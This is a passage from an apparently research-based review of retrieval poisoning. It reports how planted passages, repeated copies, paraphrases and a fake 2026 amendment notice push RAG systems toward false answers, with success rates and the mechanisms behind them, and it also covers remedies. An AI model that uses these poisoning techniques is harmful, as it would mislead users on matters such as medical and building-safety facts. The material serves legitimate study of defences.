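| 5 | 100% | 54.7% |

A single planted document brought the score to zero, although only 1.6% of the questions lost their last relevant document. With five planted documents, a model would still have had relevant evidence for more than half of the questions. The pattern was similar on NFCorpus, where five planted documents reduced the share of questions with relevant evidence from 62.2% to 55.1%. Even one planted document pushed the relevant ones further down the list.

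The score doesn't estimate how often a system would answer wrongly, because Sung and colleagues generated no answers and their planted documents carried test instructions instead of false claims. On SciFact, these instructions made almost no difference to the ranking, which depended mainly on how closely the documents matched the question. Planted documents that matched less closely reached the top ten less often. On 162 of the longer questions, those with about a fifth of the question's main words did so 39.5% of the time.

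They also planted five documents for every question at once, which added 1,500 documents to SciFact for its 300 questions. These made up 22% of SciFact and 31% of NFCorpus, more than 200 times the earlier shares. But the average number of planted documents in the top ten rose only from 5.00 to 6.34 on SciFact and from 4.22 to 6.22 on NFCorpus. The planted share of a collection is therefore a poor guide to the planted share of the context.

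### Health searches that returned mostly false text

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on medical questions in which the contexts were even more one-sided. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments. The candidate documents included helpful pages, harmful pages written by people, and adversarial documents that a language model had generated to mislead. They split all of these into overlapping 512-word segments and had a ranking model choose the ten best for each question.

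On average, 92% of the ten segments retrieved for each COVID-19 question were adversarial, as were 94% of those for the other treatments. In both sets, 5% were helpful, or about one segment for every two questions. With these segments, GPT-4.1 agreed with the medical consensus on 24.9% of the neutrally worded COVID-19 questions and 13.0% of those about the other treatments, compared with 86.3% and 88.9% without any documents.

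The researchers included six adversarial documents for every helpful one, so about 79% of the COVID-19 candidates and 77% of the others were adversarial before ranking. Ranking raised the ratio to roughly 18 adversarial segments per helpful one. The experiment tested the ranking model on a collection that was already mostly false, so it provides little evidence about how easily a few planted documents could reach the same result.

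### Retrieved every time, believed less often

When an attacker plants as many passages as the system retrieves, the planted passages that are retrieved push out evidence that might contradict them. A study of UK building rules by He left room in the context for both planted passages and contradicting evidence, and measured retrieval and answers separately. He registered the hypotheses and statistical tests in October 2026, before running the first attack.

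The collection had 850 passages from the government's building guidance. The 150 questions mostly asked for specific values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and 93 concerned life safety. The system, LightRAG, retrieves passages and also uses a graph of facts that a language model has extracted from them. It gave a DeepSeek model up to 20 passages.

He divided the questions into two groups of 75 and poisoned one group at a time, with one, three or five planted passages per question. He ran each question three times at each of these budgets, which gives 225 answers per group at each budget. By the strict measure described earlier, which excludes refusals and answers containing a correct value, none of 450 answers from the clean collection counted as a success for the attack.

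| Planted passages per question | Strict success, first group | Strict success, second group | Strict success, both groups | Correct value missing, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 37.1% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.1% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 26.7% | 24.2% | 61.1% |

The columns for both groups are averages of the published group rates. Success rose with the budget, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (trend test, p < 0.0001). At a budget of one planted passage, the success rate was already more than half the rate at a budget of five. Success rose more from three to five passages than from one to three, mainly because of the second group.

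The registered test for a budget of five used a different count, in which an attack on a question succeeded if at least two of the three answers were strict successes. By this count, the attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions (22%), the figure mentioned earlier. All three answers were strict successes for 19 of those questions, and two were for the other 14. Of the remaining questions, 24 had one strict success and 93 had none.

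The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance that the system retrieves the planted text multiplied by the chance that the model then adopts its claim. Most experiments report only the product. Here, retrieval was already at its maximum with one planted passage, because every answer cited it, yet only 13.3% of them adopted the false value under the strict definition. With three or five planted passages, the answers cited about 99% of them, so better retrieval can't explain why success almost doubled.

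The planted share of the cited references rose from about 22% at a budget of one planted document to about 42% at five. The number of other references also grew, from about 3.5 per answer to 7. In effect, the study added planted documents rather than swapping them for true ones, so a loss of true passages probably didn't cause the extra errors, although the total number of references also grew, from about 4.5 to 12.

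The shares describe the passages that the answers cited, which may differ from those the model read. If all 20 places in the context were full, five planted passages would have been 25% of the passages and one would have been 5%. Each poisoned collection also held the planted passages for all 75 questions in the group, up to 375 beside the 850 genuine ones, so some of the other references could have been passages planted for a different question. Any such spillover did limited harm, since accuracy on questions outside the poisoned group was 4 percentage points lower than in the clean run, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.13).

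Five planted passages succeeded much less often here than in the experiments by Zou and colleagues, where they took nearly every place in the context. The newer model and the extra room in the context probably help explain the difference, as does the stricter scoring.

A second attack separates retrieval from belief in another way. He planted five passages per question that targeted the system's graph of facts. At least one of them appeared among the references in 428 of 429 answers, but the attack succeeded on only 22 of the 150 questions, compared with 33 for the first attack. Almost equal success at retrieval thus led to a third fewer false answers. (The attack could not be built for seven of the questions, which count as failures, but leaving them out does not change the direction of the result.)

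Strict scoring can also miss false claims that the model accepts. In three further cases, He planted a notice of an invented 2026 amendment that changed one value in the rules. All 18 answers cited the notice and repeated its false value, but none counted as a strict success because each also gave the correct value. A typical answer gave the true stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 edition's figure, then gave 900 mm as the amendment's replacement.

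## Do models side with the majority of passages?

He's attack on the building rules produced more false answers with five planted passages than with one, so the number of false passages matters. It doesn't show how a model combines passages that disagree. In experiments, models lean towards the better-supported answer, but researchers often overstate this result by saying that models follow the majority. Models quite often choose an answer supported by one passage over an answer supported by two, and the first passage supporting an answer usually has more effect than the second.

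### Three rules a model might follow

A model might combine f false passages, all for the same answer, with t true ones in at least three ways.

- Strict majority vote: the model gives the false answer if f is larger than t and the true answer if t is larger than f.
- Proportional adoption: the model gives the false answer with probability f / (f + t).
- Adding up evidence: log-odds of the false answer = a + w(f − t).

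The log-odds of an answer with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, and 88% has about 2. Negative values mirror these, so −1 corresponds to 27%. Log-odds of x convert back to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The scale is useful because separate pieces of evidence can add up on it, while adding probabilities would soon give more than 100%.

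In the third rule, a is the model's starting point, which includes whatever it learned in training, and w is the weight of each passage. The table uses the illustrative values a = −1 and w = 1, which do not come from any model.

| Passages | Majority vote | Proportional | Adding up evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false, 2 true | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| 2 false, 4 true | 0% | 33% | 5% |
| 2 false, 1 true | 100% | 67% | 50% |
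| 4 false, 2 true | 100% | 67% | 73% |
| 1 false, 1 true | tie | 50% | 27% |
| 2 false, 2 true | tie | 50% | 27% |

The first two rows separate the rules most clearly. Under the third rule, one false passage against two true ones gives the false answer log-odds of −1 + (1 − 2) = −2, or a probability of about 12%. Two against four gives −1 + (2 − 4) = −3, or about 5%, because doubling both counts doubles the true side's lead. The majority vote and the proportional rule predict no difference, since the false share is one third both times. An experiment that changes only the share can't detect this effect, because it never compares different counts at the same share.

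If a model always gives the answer it finds more probable, the third rule becomes a majority vote with a handicap. With a = −1 and w = 1, the false side needs a lead of at least two passages to win. With a = 0, any lead is enough, so the rule is the same as a strict majority vote.

### The origin of the "majority rule"

In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, leaned towards the claim that appeared more often in the passages it was given. They called this the principle of majority rule. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions with true and misleading passages in ratios of 2:0, 2:1, 2:2, 1:2 and 0:2, then repeated this with contexts of 5, 10 and 20 passages. They measured how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the response.

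Jin and colleagues published these results as a graph without a table of values. Even exact values could not have distinguished a majority vote from the other two rules, because under all three rules, errors would increase as the false share rises from 0% to 100% across the five ratios. Comparing the three context lengths might have helped, but a longer context also contains more text, and they suspect that too much text makes the model lose focus.

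The same paper gives figures for a second experiment, which used equal numbers of misleading and true passages, so neither side had a majority. Llama 2 7B's responses contained on average 50% of the false answer's wording and 43% of the correct answer's, down from 62% without misleading passages. Five of the eight models reproduced more of the false answer than of the correct one, but ChatGPT reproduced clearly more of the correct one (61% against 47%). Models could therefore favor one answer without a majority of passages supporting it, and which answer they favored depended on the model. The misleading passages may also have been easier to use, since ChatGPT had written them for the question and the true ones came from Wikipedia.

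### One passage against two

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave eight models passages supporting two competing answers in different ratios. They first asked each model a question without passages and had it write out the background to its answer, which they used as a passage supporting that answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. For larger sets, the researchers added text from Wikipedia or other human-written facts, and generated more passages when one side had too few. Each model saw the passages in random order and chose between its own answer, the other answer and "uncertain".

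The table gives the percentage of times the model kept its own answer, leaving out the "uncertain" responses. The questions come from PopQA, a set about people, places and works. (The published caption describes the ratios differently, but its percentages match the counts here.)

| For own answer | For other answer | Share for own answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Average of eight models |
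|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 | 33.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 | 80.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 96.7 |

Xie and colleagues concluded that models "follow the herd", and answers do move with the balance of passages. But if models always sided with the majority, the first two rows would match, because the other answer has the majority in both. Only PaLM 2 had the same figure, 15.8%, in both rows. Against a two-to-one majority, ChatGPT kept its answer 30% of the time and GPT-4 half the time. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning, five of the eight models sided with the single passage supporting their own answer more often than with the two against it.

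The proportional rule fits the results better. The PopQA average in the first three rows is within about five points of the share of passages. But models kept their own answers more often than the rule predicts in the last three rows with passages on both sides and in the StrategyQA results. Individual models also differ a good deal, and at one passage against two on PopQA, the eight range from 15.8% to 50.3%.

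Under the third rule, every extra passage should move the total by the same amount, w, which we can test by converting the percentages to log-odds. ChatGPT's log-odds are −3.3 with two passages against its answer and none for it. The first supporting passage raises them by 2.4 and the second by only 1.4. Starting from two passages for its answer and none against, the first opposing passage lowers them by 4.4 and the second by 1.3. In each direction, the first passage has a larger effect than the second for seven of the eight models on PopQA. The exact size of the first step is uncertain because small percentage changes near 0% and 100% produce large changes in log-odds (a fall from 99.8% to 99.0% lowers them by 1.6). Still, a constant weight per passage fits badly, because the passage that breaks up a unanimous context causes the largest change.

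The rows with equal numbers are hard to explain with any of the three rules. Moving from one passage on each side to two on each side changes neither the share nor the difference, yet the average rate at which models kept their own answers rose from 54% to 64%, with increases in seven of the eight models. ChatGPT went from favouring the other answer to favouring its own. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that passages matching a model's own belief have more influence than those contradicting it, so adding one of each shifts the total. The mixture of sources is another possible cause, because the second pair of passages could include human-written text and the first pair did not. On StrategyQA the effect was weaker, with ChatGPT going from 50.0% to 48.9% and GPT-4 from 72.8% to 72.9%.

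These percentages measure how consistently the model kept to its earlier answer, which was often wrong. Without passages, 44.6% of ChatGPT's answers to PopQA questions were correct and 44.4% were wrong. A lone passage that the model followed over two others could therefore be true or false.

The same study supports counting only the passages that give an answer. When the researchers gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its own answer, one supporting a different answer and one irrelevant passage, it gave its own answer in 48% of the cases where it chose one of the two. With three irrelevant passages, the figure was still 48%. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from 65% to 68%. The added irrelevant passages therefore barely changed how often each model chose its own answer over the other, though they raised the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that matched neither from 2.6% to 13.1%.

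### Agreement with the majority in GroupQA

The experiments so far used at most a few passages per answer, and most of those passages were machine-written. Naphade built a larger dataset, GroupQA, from ordinary web pages. It contains 15,058 documents and 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable.

GPT-4o wrote the candidate questions across 95 topics. Naphade turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and collected the top ten results for each. Language models labelled every page as arguing for yes or for no, and a manual check of 100 labels found 99 correct. Naphade kept only the questions with at least one page on each side. The model under test then read the most relevant paragraph of each remaining page. Each question had about nine of these paragraphs, and overall they were almost evenly divided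 between yes and no.

With all the documents in the context, the four models agreed with the majority of the documents on 68% to 73% of questions. The models may have followed the majority, or they may have already held the same opinion. Prior agreement is likely because the search results and the models' training text both come largely from the web. Comparing these rates with the agreement rate before the models read any documents would help separate the two explanations, but Naphade does not report that earlier rate.

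Other figures in the paper narrow down what that rate could have been. "Yes" probabilities below are averages over all questions.

| Model | "Yes" without documents | "Yes" with all documents | Agreement with majority | Answers that changed | Lowest possible agreement without documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.551 | 0.629 | 73% | 17.1% | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 0.640 | 0.641 | 68% | 21.5% | 47% |
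| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.681 | 0.688 | 69% | 12.1% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.607 | 0.671 | 70% | 10.4% | 60% |

Llama-3.1-70B's average probability of answering "yes" rose only from 0.681 to 0.688, but the documents could still have influenced its answers. If most passages supported "yes" on half the questions and "no" on the other half, the probability could have shifted towards the majority on every question while the average stayed about the same.

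Naphade also reports the average size of the change regardless of direction, so increases and decreases can't cancel out. For Llama-3.1-70B it is 0.0074, less than one percentage point. The paper's figures are not quite consistent, though, which weakens what would otherwise be nearly conclusive evidence. For DeepSeek, the same measure is 0.075, less than the 0.078 difference between its two averages, which is impossible if both figures describe the same questions. The paper's text also gives Llama's average increase as 0.074, ten times what the table implies.

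The number of changed answers puts a safer limit on how much the documents could have raised agreement with the majority, assuming it compares answers given without documents to answers given with all of them. Agreement can change only on a question where the answer changes. Llama-3.1-70B changed 12.1% of its answers, so the documents added at most 12 points to its agreement rate, and it must have agreed with the majority on at least about 57% of questions without them. For Qwen3-32B, the documents added at most 10 points, and the minimum without them is 60%. Most of the agreement for these two models was therefore present without the documents. For Gemini, the limit is 21 points, which is too high to settle much.

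The models could usually tell which side a document was on. At least 89.8% of the time, they recognised that the documents conflicted, and they attributed the right stance to at least 76.2% of the documents. Failing to notice the disagreement therefore can't be the main reason they changed so few answers.

Models also sometimes kept their answers when every document opposed them. In Naphade's test with only distinct opposing documents, between 63% and 68% of answers changed, depending on the model, whereas a strict majority vote would have changed all of them. Keeping an answer may have been sensible in many of these cases, though, because the questions are contested and the labelling models rated three quarters of the documents as weak evidence.

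### Changing the count and the share separately

The most direct test would use the same questions and passages of equal quality, and compare the results for one false and two true passages with the results for two false and four true. None of the experiments here does exactly that, but several newer ones vary the count in other ways that are relevant to the three rules.

The simplest of these is to hold the share at 100% and raise the count. Zhu and colleagues came close to this, because their research agents may often have found nothing to contradict the false conclusion. Average endorsement jumped to 54.7% with one misleading document, then was 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three, 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five. If each document added 1 to the log-odds, as in the illustrative example, endorsement would have risen from 54.7% with one document to 98% with five. The flat response fits a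 rule based on share better, although a proportional rule would put every figure near 100%. Some agents, or agents on some tasks, may have resisted the false conclusion however many documents supported it.

Naphade started some questions from a balanced pair, one document for each answer, and then added documents against the model's initial answer. Adding three opposing documents gives a lead of three whether the context starts empty or with a balanced pair, where the count becomes four to one. The majority vote and the third rule therefore predict the same result in both cases. The proportional rule predicts fewer changes from the balanced start, because the opposing share is 80% instead of 100%. Answers changed substantially less often from the balanced start, and it took more documents to change them. A single document supporting the model's initial answer therefore seems to offset more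 than one opposing document.

Evidence from a different kind of task suggests that models respond to counts rather than shares. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models read records about two groups and chose between them. In one version, the larger group had 16 positive and 8 negative records, and the smaller had 9 positive and 4 negative. The smaller group had the higher share of positive records (69% against 67%), but the larger had the bigger surplus of positive over negative records (8 against 5). In a second version, the larger group had 14 positive and 8 negative records, and the smaller had 8 and 4. Models chose the smaller group significantly less than half the time in seven of eight settings.

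Choosing the larger group fits with adding up evidence rather than comparing rates, which would have favored the other group. But the rates were very close, and a model that only counted positive records would also have chosen the larger group. Records about a group also differ from passages that contradict each other about a single fact.

### Why later passages may add less

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured the effect of each additional rival claim while keeping the context length fixed. Each context contained one true sentence stating a secret code, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Other sentences in the same format filled the rest, and some of them gave the river a different code. Liu recorded how far the probability of the correct code fell, in nats, compared with a context that held only the true sentence. A loss of one nat divides the probability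 by about 2.7.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, the average losses with zero to five rivals were 0.03, 1.37, 2.24, 2.48, 2.71 and 3.26 nats, and 3.45 with six or more. The first rival cut the correct code's probability to roughly a quarter, and the second cut it to roughly a tenth. The first added 1.34 nats of loss, the second added 0.87, and the next four added about 0.3 each on average. Under the third rule, with a constant w, later rivals would have added at least as much loss as the first. If the model had picked one of the competing sentences at random, the loss added by each new rival would also have shrunk, but the total would have been smaller (1.95 nats with six rivals).

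The rivals in this experiment usually disagreed with one another as well as with the true sentence, so they did not form a majority for any single false code. The damage came from competition. A likely mechanism is attention, the step in which a language model decides how much each part of the text contributes to the next word. The attention on the true sentence is

exp(s) / (exp(s) + sum of exp(sⱼ) over everything else),

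where s is the true sentence's relevance score and sⱼ are the scores of the other parts. If n rivals have the same score as the true sentence and everything else scores very low, this becomes 1 / (1 + n), which is the true sentence's share. The first rival takes half the attention and the fifth takes about three percentage points. Across five small models, the attention left on the true sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, compared with 2% to 8% for the length of the text. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so these results show a strong association without establishing the cause.

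The same arithmetic appears in *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026), which varied the share of distracting passages in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The distractors were on the topic of the question but did not contain an answer, so they made no false claim. Accuracy fell fastest when the first distractors were added. In one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of the total loss, compared with 10% if the decline had been linear. The paper derives this pattern from the attention formula, whose denominator grows steadily with the share of distractors, so each equal increase removes less attention than the last. The effect of adding passages can therefore level off early even if the model is not weighing how many passages support each answer.

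Messages that agree also have diminishing effects when they arrive one after another. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems with proposed answers from a user or a software tool, and measured the effect of each message alone and of two together. When two messages proposed the same answer and each alone would have moved the log-odds by 1, the two together moved them by about 1.3 to 1.6, depending on the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) includes a similar slowdown in its mathematical model of how examples in a prompt change a language model's behaviour. The mathematical model starts from prior log-odds, as the third rule does, but the evidence grows as a power of the number of examples instead of by an equal amount with each example.

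A modified third rule, in which each additional passage on a side adds less and the two sides can have different weights, would fit these results better than any of the three simple rules. It would also be harder to refute, because it has more adjustable numbers. None of these experiments fits such a rule to mixtures of true and false retrieved passages and then checks its predictions on new mixtures.

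### A majority of passages or a majority of sources

The number of passages can differ from the number of sources behind them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on invented people, buildings and events, so the models could have no prior knowledge of them. The models received one table of facts from a government agency and a conflicting table from a social media user, a kind of source they generally trusted less.

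The researchers then added a second supporter to the social media side in two ways. When two users each had an identical table, all 13 models switched to the social media version, and the preference moved by an average of 33.9 percentage points. When a single table named both users in its heading, the models still preferred the government's version, and the preference moved by only 6.2 points. Both setups had two users against one agency, so a model that counted sources would have responded the same way to both. The number of tables made the difference, and a second copy from the same user had almost as much effect as one from a new user.

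### When a majority deserves to win

Following a majority is reasonable if the sources are independent and more often right than wrong. If each source answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability r, a passage for the false answer multiplies the odds of that answer by r / (1 − r), and a passage for the true answer divides them by the same amount. Taking logs gives the third rule, with w = log(r / (1 − r)). Kawada and Kellis use this calculation as their standard of rational behaviour. The illustrative weight of 1 corresponds to sources that are right about 73% of the time.

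If sources are independent and each is right 73% of the time, the majority of three is right 82% of the time and the majority of five 87%. If each source is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of five 32%, so adding passages makes the majority less reliable. If each source is right exactly 50% of the time, the passages provide no evidence, however many there are. Five passages that all repeat one source that is right 73% of the time are also right 73% of the time.

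Agreement is even stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. If there are ten possible answers and errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the weight of a source that is right 73% of the time rises from about 1 to 3.2. Two passages that name the same unlikely singer for a band would normally deserve considerable trust. An attacker who plants several passages for one target answer produces the same kind of agreement, but those passages share an author and are all false.

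## Do copies of one claim count as much as independent sources?

A second passage that agrees with the first adds evidence for a claim only if the two could have disagreed. Two reporters who each check a fact may reach different answers, so a mistake is less likely when they agree. A reprint of the first reporter's article repeats its claims whether they are right or wrong, so it adds no evidence.

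### The value of a second report

Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the start, and sources that are each right 65% of the time. After one report of "yes", the probability of yes is 65%, or odds of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a second "yes":

new odds = old odds × P(second report is yes, if yes is true) / P(second report is yes, if no is true).

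For an independent report, this ratio is again 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86, so the odds rise to 3.45, which is a probability of 78%. A third independent report would raise the probability to 86%. A copy of a "yes" is a "yes" whether the true answer is yes or no, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. The probability then stays at 65% however many copies are added.

Many real passages fall between these cases. For example, two articles may rely on the same press release, but one may add an interview. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the weight of three agreeing reports from one source at different levels of dependence, measured as the correlation between the correctness of any two reports. At 0, their errors are unrelated, and at 1, the reports always match. The last column below converts these weights into probabilities, again assuming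 that each report is right 65% of the time and that the claim starts with a 50% probability of being true.

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Counting every source exactly once is therefore correct only for perfect copies. At any lower level of dependence, it throws some evidence away.

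The text alone may not reveal whether reports are copies or independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based only on the reports' content can be right in both cases. In the example above, two matching reports justify 65% if one is a copy and 78% if they are independent, so any single answer is at least six points off in one of the two cases. A reader must know where the passages came from or guess from clues such as identical wording.

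### Paraphrases and distinct documents in GroupQA

Naphade compared the effect of adding different web paragraphs to the context with that of adding new paraphrases of a single paragraph, written by a version of GPT-4o. The test used 200 GroupQA questions and up to ten documents per context, all opposing the model's initial answer.

| Model | Flip rate, distinct | Flip rate, paraphrased | Flip threshold, distinct | Flip threshold, paraphrased |
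|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

A model that discounted repetition would change its answer more often with distinct documents than with paraphrases. All four models changed their answers more often with paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama's flip rate was higher with distinct documents when it saw only one or two, but higher with paraphrases after that. When Llama did change its answer, it needed an average of 1.27 distinct documents or 1.67 paraphrases. These averages don't show which type changed more answers, because they leave out the questions on which the answer stayed the same.

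The two thresholds also describe different sets of questions. Paraphrases changed Llama's answer on about 14 more questions than distinct documents did. If changing the answers to the other questions took as many paraphrases as distinct documents, those 14 would have needed an average of 5.3 paraphrases each to raise the threshold from 1.27 to 1.67. The same calculation gives 5.7 to 8.4 paraphrases for the other three models. Part of the difference in thresholds may therefore come from questions whose answers changed only after many paraphrases.

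GroupQA has only about 4.6 documents per side for each question, so the distinct documents would typically run out at around five, whereas GPT-4o can keep producing paraphrases up to ten. Some of the extra flips could then reflect a larger number of opposing documents rather than repetition. The paper doesn't explain how Naphade handled questions with too few distinct documents. Comparing the two conditions only up to the last available distinct document would remove this problem.

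The paraphrased document may also have been unusually persuasive. GroupQA's paragraphs vary a lot in quality, and one of the published examples of a "no" document, on whether diamond mining helps local economies, is a bibliography entry. A distinct set can mix weak paragraphs like this with clear arguments, while paraphrases of one clear argument are all clear. Choosing the paragraph at random should offset part of this advantage, since the choice would sometimes be a weak one. But GPT-4o probably made even poor paragraphs easier to follow, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured text written by language models. An experimenter could test both explanations by having GPT-4o rewrite every distinct document once, and by repeating each of a question's documents in turn instead of choosing one.

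Paraphrased copies had less of an advantage once the context already held one document for each answer. For Llama-3.1-70B, added paraphrases lost their effect faster, and distinct documents had more influence. Naphade found this consistently only for that model. With the smaller models, paraphrases still had more influence in some settings. Search results that mix true and false passages are more like this balanced start than like a context where every document agrees, so the higher flip rates for paraphrases are weak evidence of how repetition affects answers in a mixed context.

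Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect, the human tendency to rate repeated statements as truer, but the comparison doesn't hold for every model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested four models by having them rate statements, some of which they had seen repeatedly in a simulated news feed. Repetition specifically raised truth ratings for Gemma-3-4B, while Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements higher on every attribute. Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings rose slightly, and GPT-5-nano's didn't rise.

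### Copied news about people who don't exist

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, whom the models could not have known about beforehand. Each claim was supported by short reports from invented news outlets, and the models were asked whether it was true. The study repeated reports as exact copies, which avoids the question of whether a paraphrase improved the text. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

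| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

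The two smaller models treated reprints as confirmation. With three copies from three outlets, Llama accepted 52 claims that it had rejected with one report, and it still accepted every claim it had accepted before. The names of the outlets mattered at least as much as the repetition, because three copies from a single outlet did not lead Llama to accept any claim it had rejected. Phi4's answers were affected by both the repetition and the outlet names.

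Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to discounting copies. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, a difference that could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. Different wording is a poor sign of independence, because all three reports could come from one story, and an attacker can easily reword a passage with a language model.

More copies of a claim did not always increase acceptance. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The longer context may explain Llama's drop, because Llama also accepted fewer claims when the three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. It can't explain phi4's drop, because phi4 still accepted 93% of claims in that longer context.

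The note about a shared wire story should have returned each model's acceptance rate to its rate for one report. It had no significant effect on the two smaller models, and it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to zero, below the 64% for a single report. Gemini Pro also rejected true claims about invented people when the note was attached, so it seems to have been reacting to a warning more than counting sources. None of these contexts contained a report that denied the claim, so the experiment measures how readily models accept an uncontested claim from copies. A contradicting report might have changed the rates.

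### When repetition beats a preferred source

Schuster and colleagues tested whether repeating a claim could outweigh models' preference for the source of a competing claim. They asked 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to choose between two tables that differed in one invented fact, such as a date of birth. They built 7,440 such pairs and invented sources of four kinds: government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals. They measured source preference as the change in an answer's probability when they added source names to the same two tables, and they showed the tables in both orders.

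Overall, the models ranked government above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Eleven models produced the overall ranking when the researchers let them reply that the question couldn't be answered.

The researchers then gave the social media version more support than the government version. All 13 models switched to the social media version when two users each had an identical table, but most of the effect disappeared when a single table named both users. That points to repeated text, rather than a majority of sources, as the cause. In a third test, both identical tables came from the same user, so the text was repeated without a majority of sources. The preference moved by 30.0 percentage points, compared with 33.9 for two users, and the ranking again reversed in all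 13 models. A second copy of a user's own table, which adds no evidence, had almost 90% of the effect of a matching table from another user.

Repeating a table with no named source also reversed most models' preference for information from a named source. Repetition had an even stronger effect when no sources were named, so source names seem to weaken it somewhat.

Schuster and colleagues describe this as a preference for repeated tokens. Dividing text into separate records may also matter, even if no words repeat. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words from one document either as one record or as four records of 40 words, keeping the words and their order the same. For four small models, splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. The four-record version also had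 more headers and separators. When the researchers equalised these, the increase ranged from 0.6 to 13 points. Record boundaries alone can therefore add weight, though usually less than in the first comparison. In a further test with invented product reviews, splitting the text lowered the probability for one of the four models, Mistral-7B.

### Instructions and retraining

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model fully returned to its original ranking. The instruction worked somewhat better when one user repeated a table than when two users agreed.

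The researchers also retrained the smallest Gemma model, Gemma-3-4B. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy as the student. The teacher always saw two conflicting tables. The student saw the same two tables, and also a version in which one of them appeared twice. Training reduced

0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition),

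where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of answer probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's original source preferences. The second pushes the student to answer as if the extra copy were not there.

The training used 1,500 examples built from 12 invented entities, with newspapers and individuals as sources. For the test, the researchers used 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources, and also told the student model to consider credibility. When a government table was paired with a table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The preference for government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, which is 72.5% of its original size. When government was paired with social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78%, from 33.2 to 7.2 points,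 but the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

The result also held for kinds of source that weren't in the training data. But the published reductions reflect retraining and an instruction together, and they come from one small model that read tables with exact copies. The experiment also didn't test whether the model still gives proper weight to independent confirmation. A model could pass a test of repetition by ignoring any second report of a claim, even an independent one.

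### Newer models with full information

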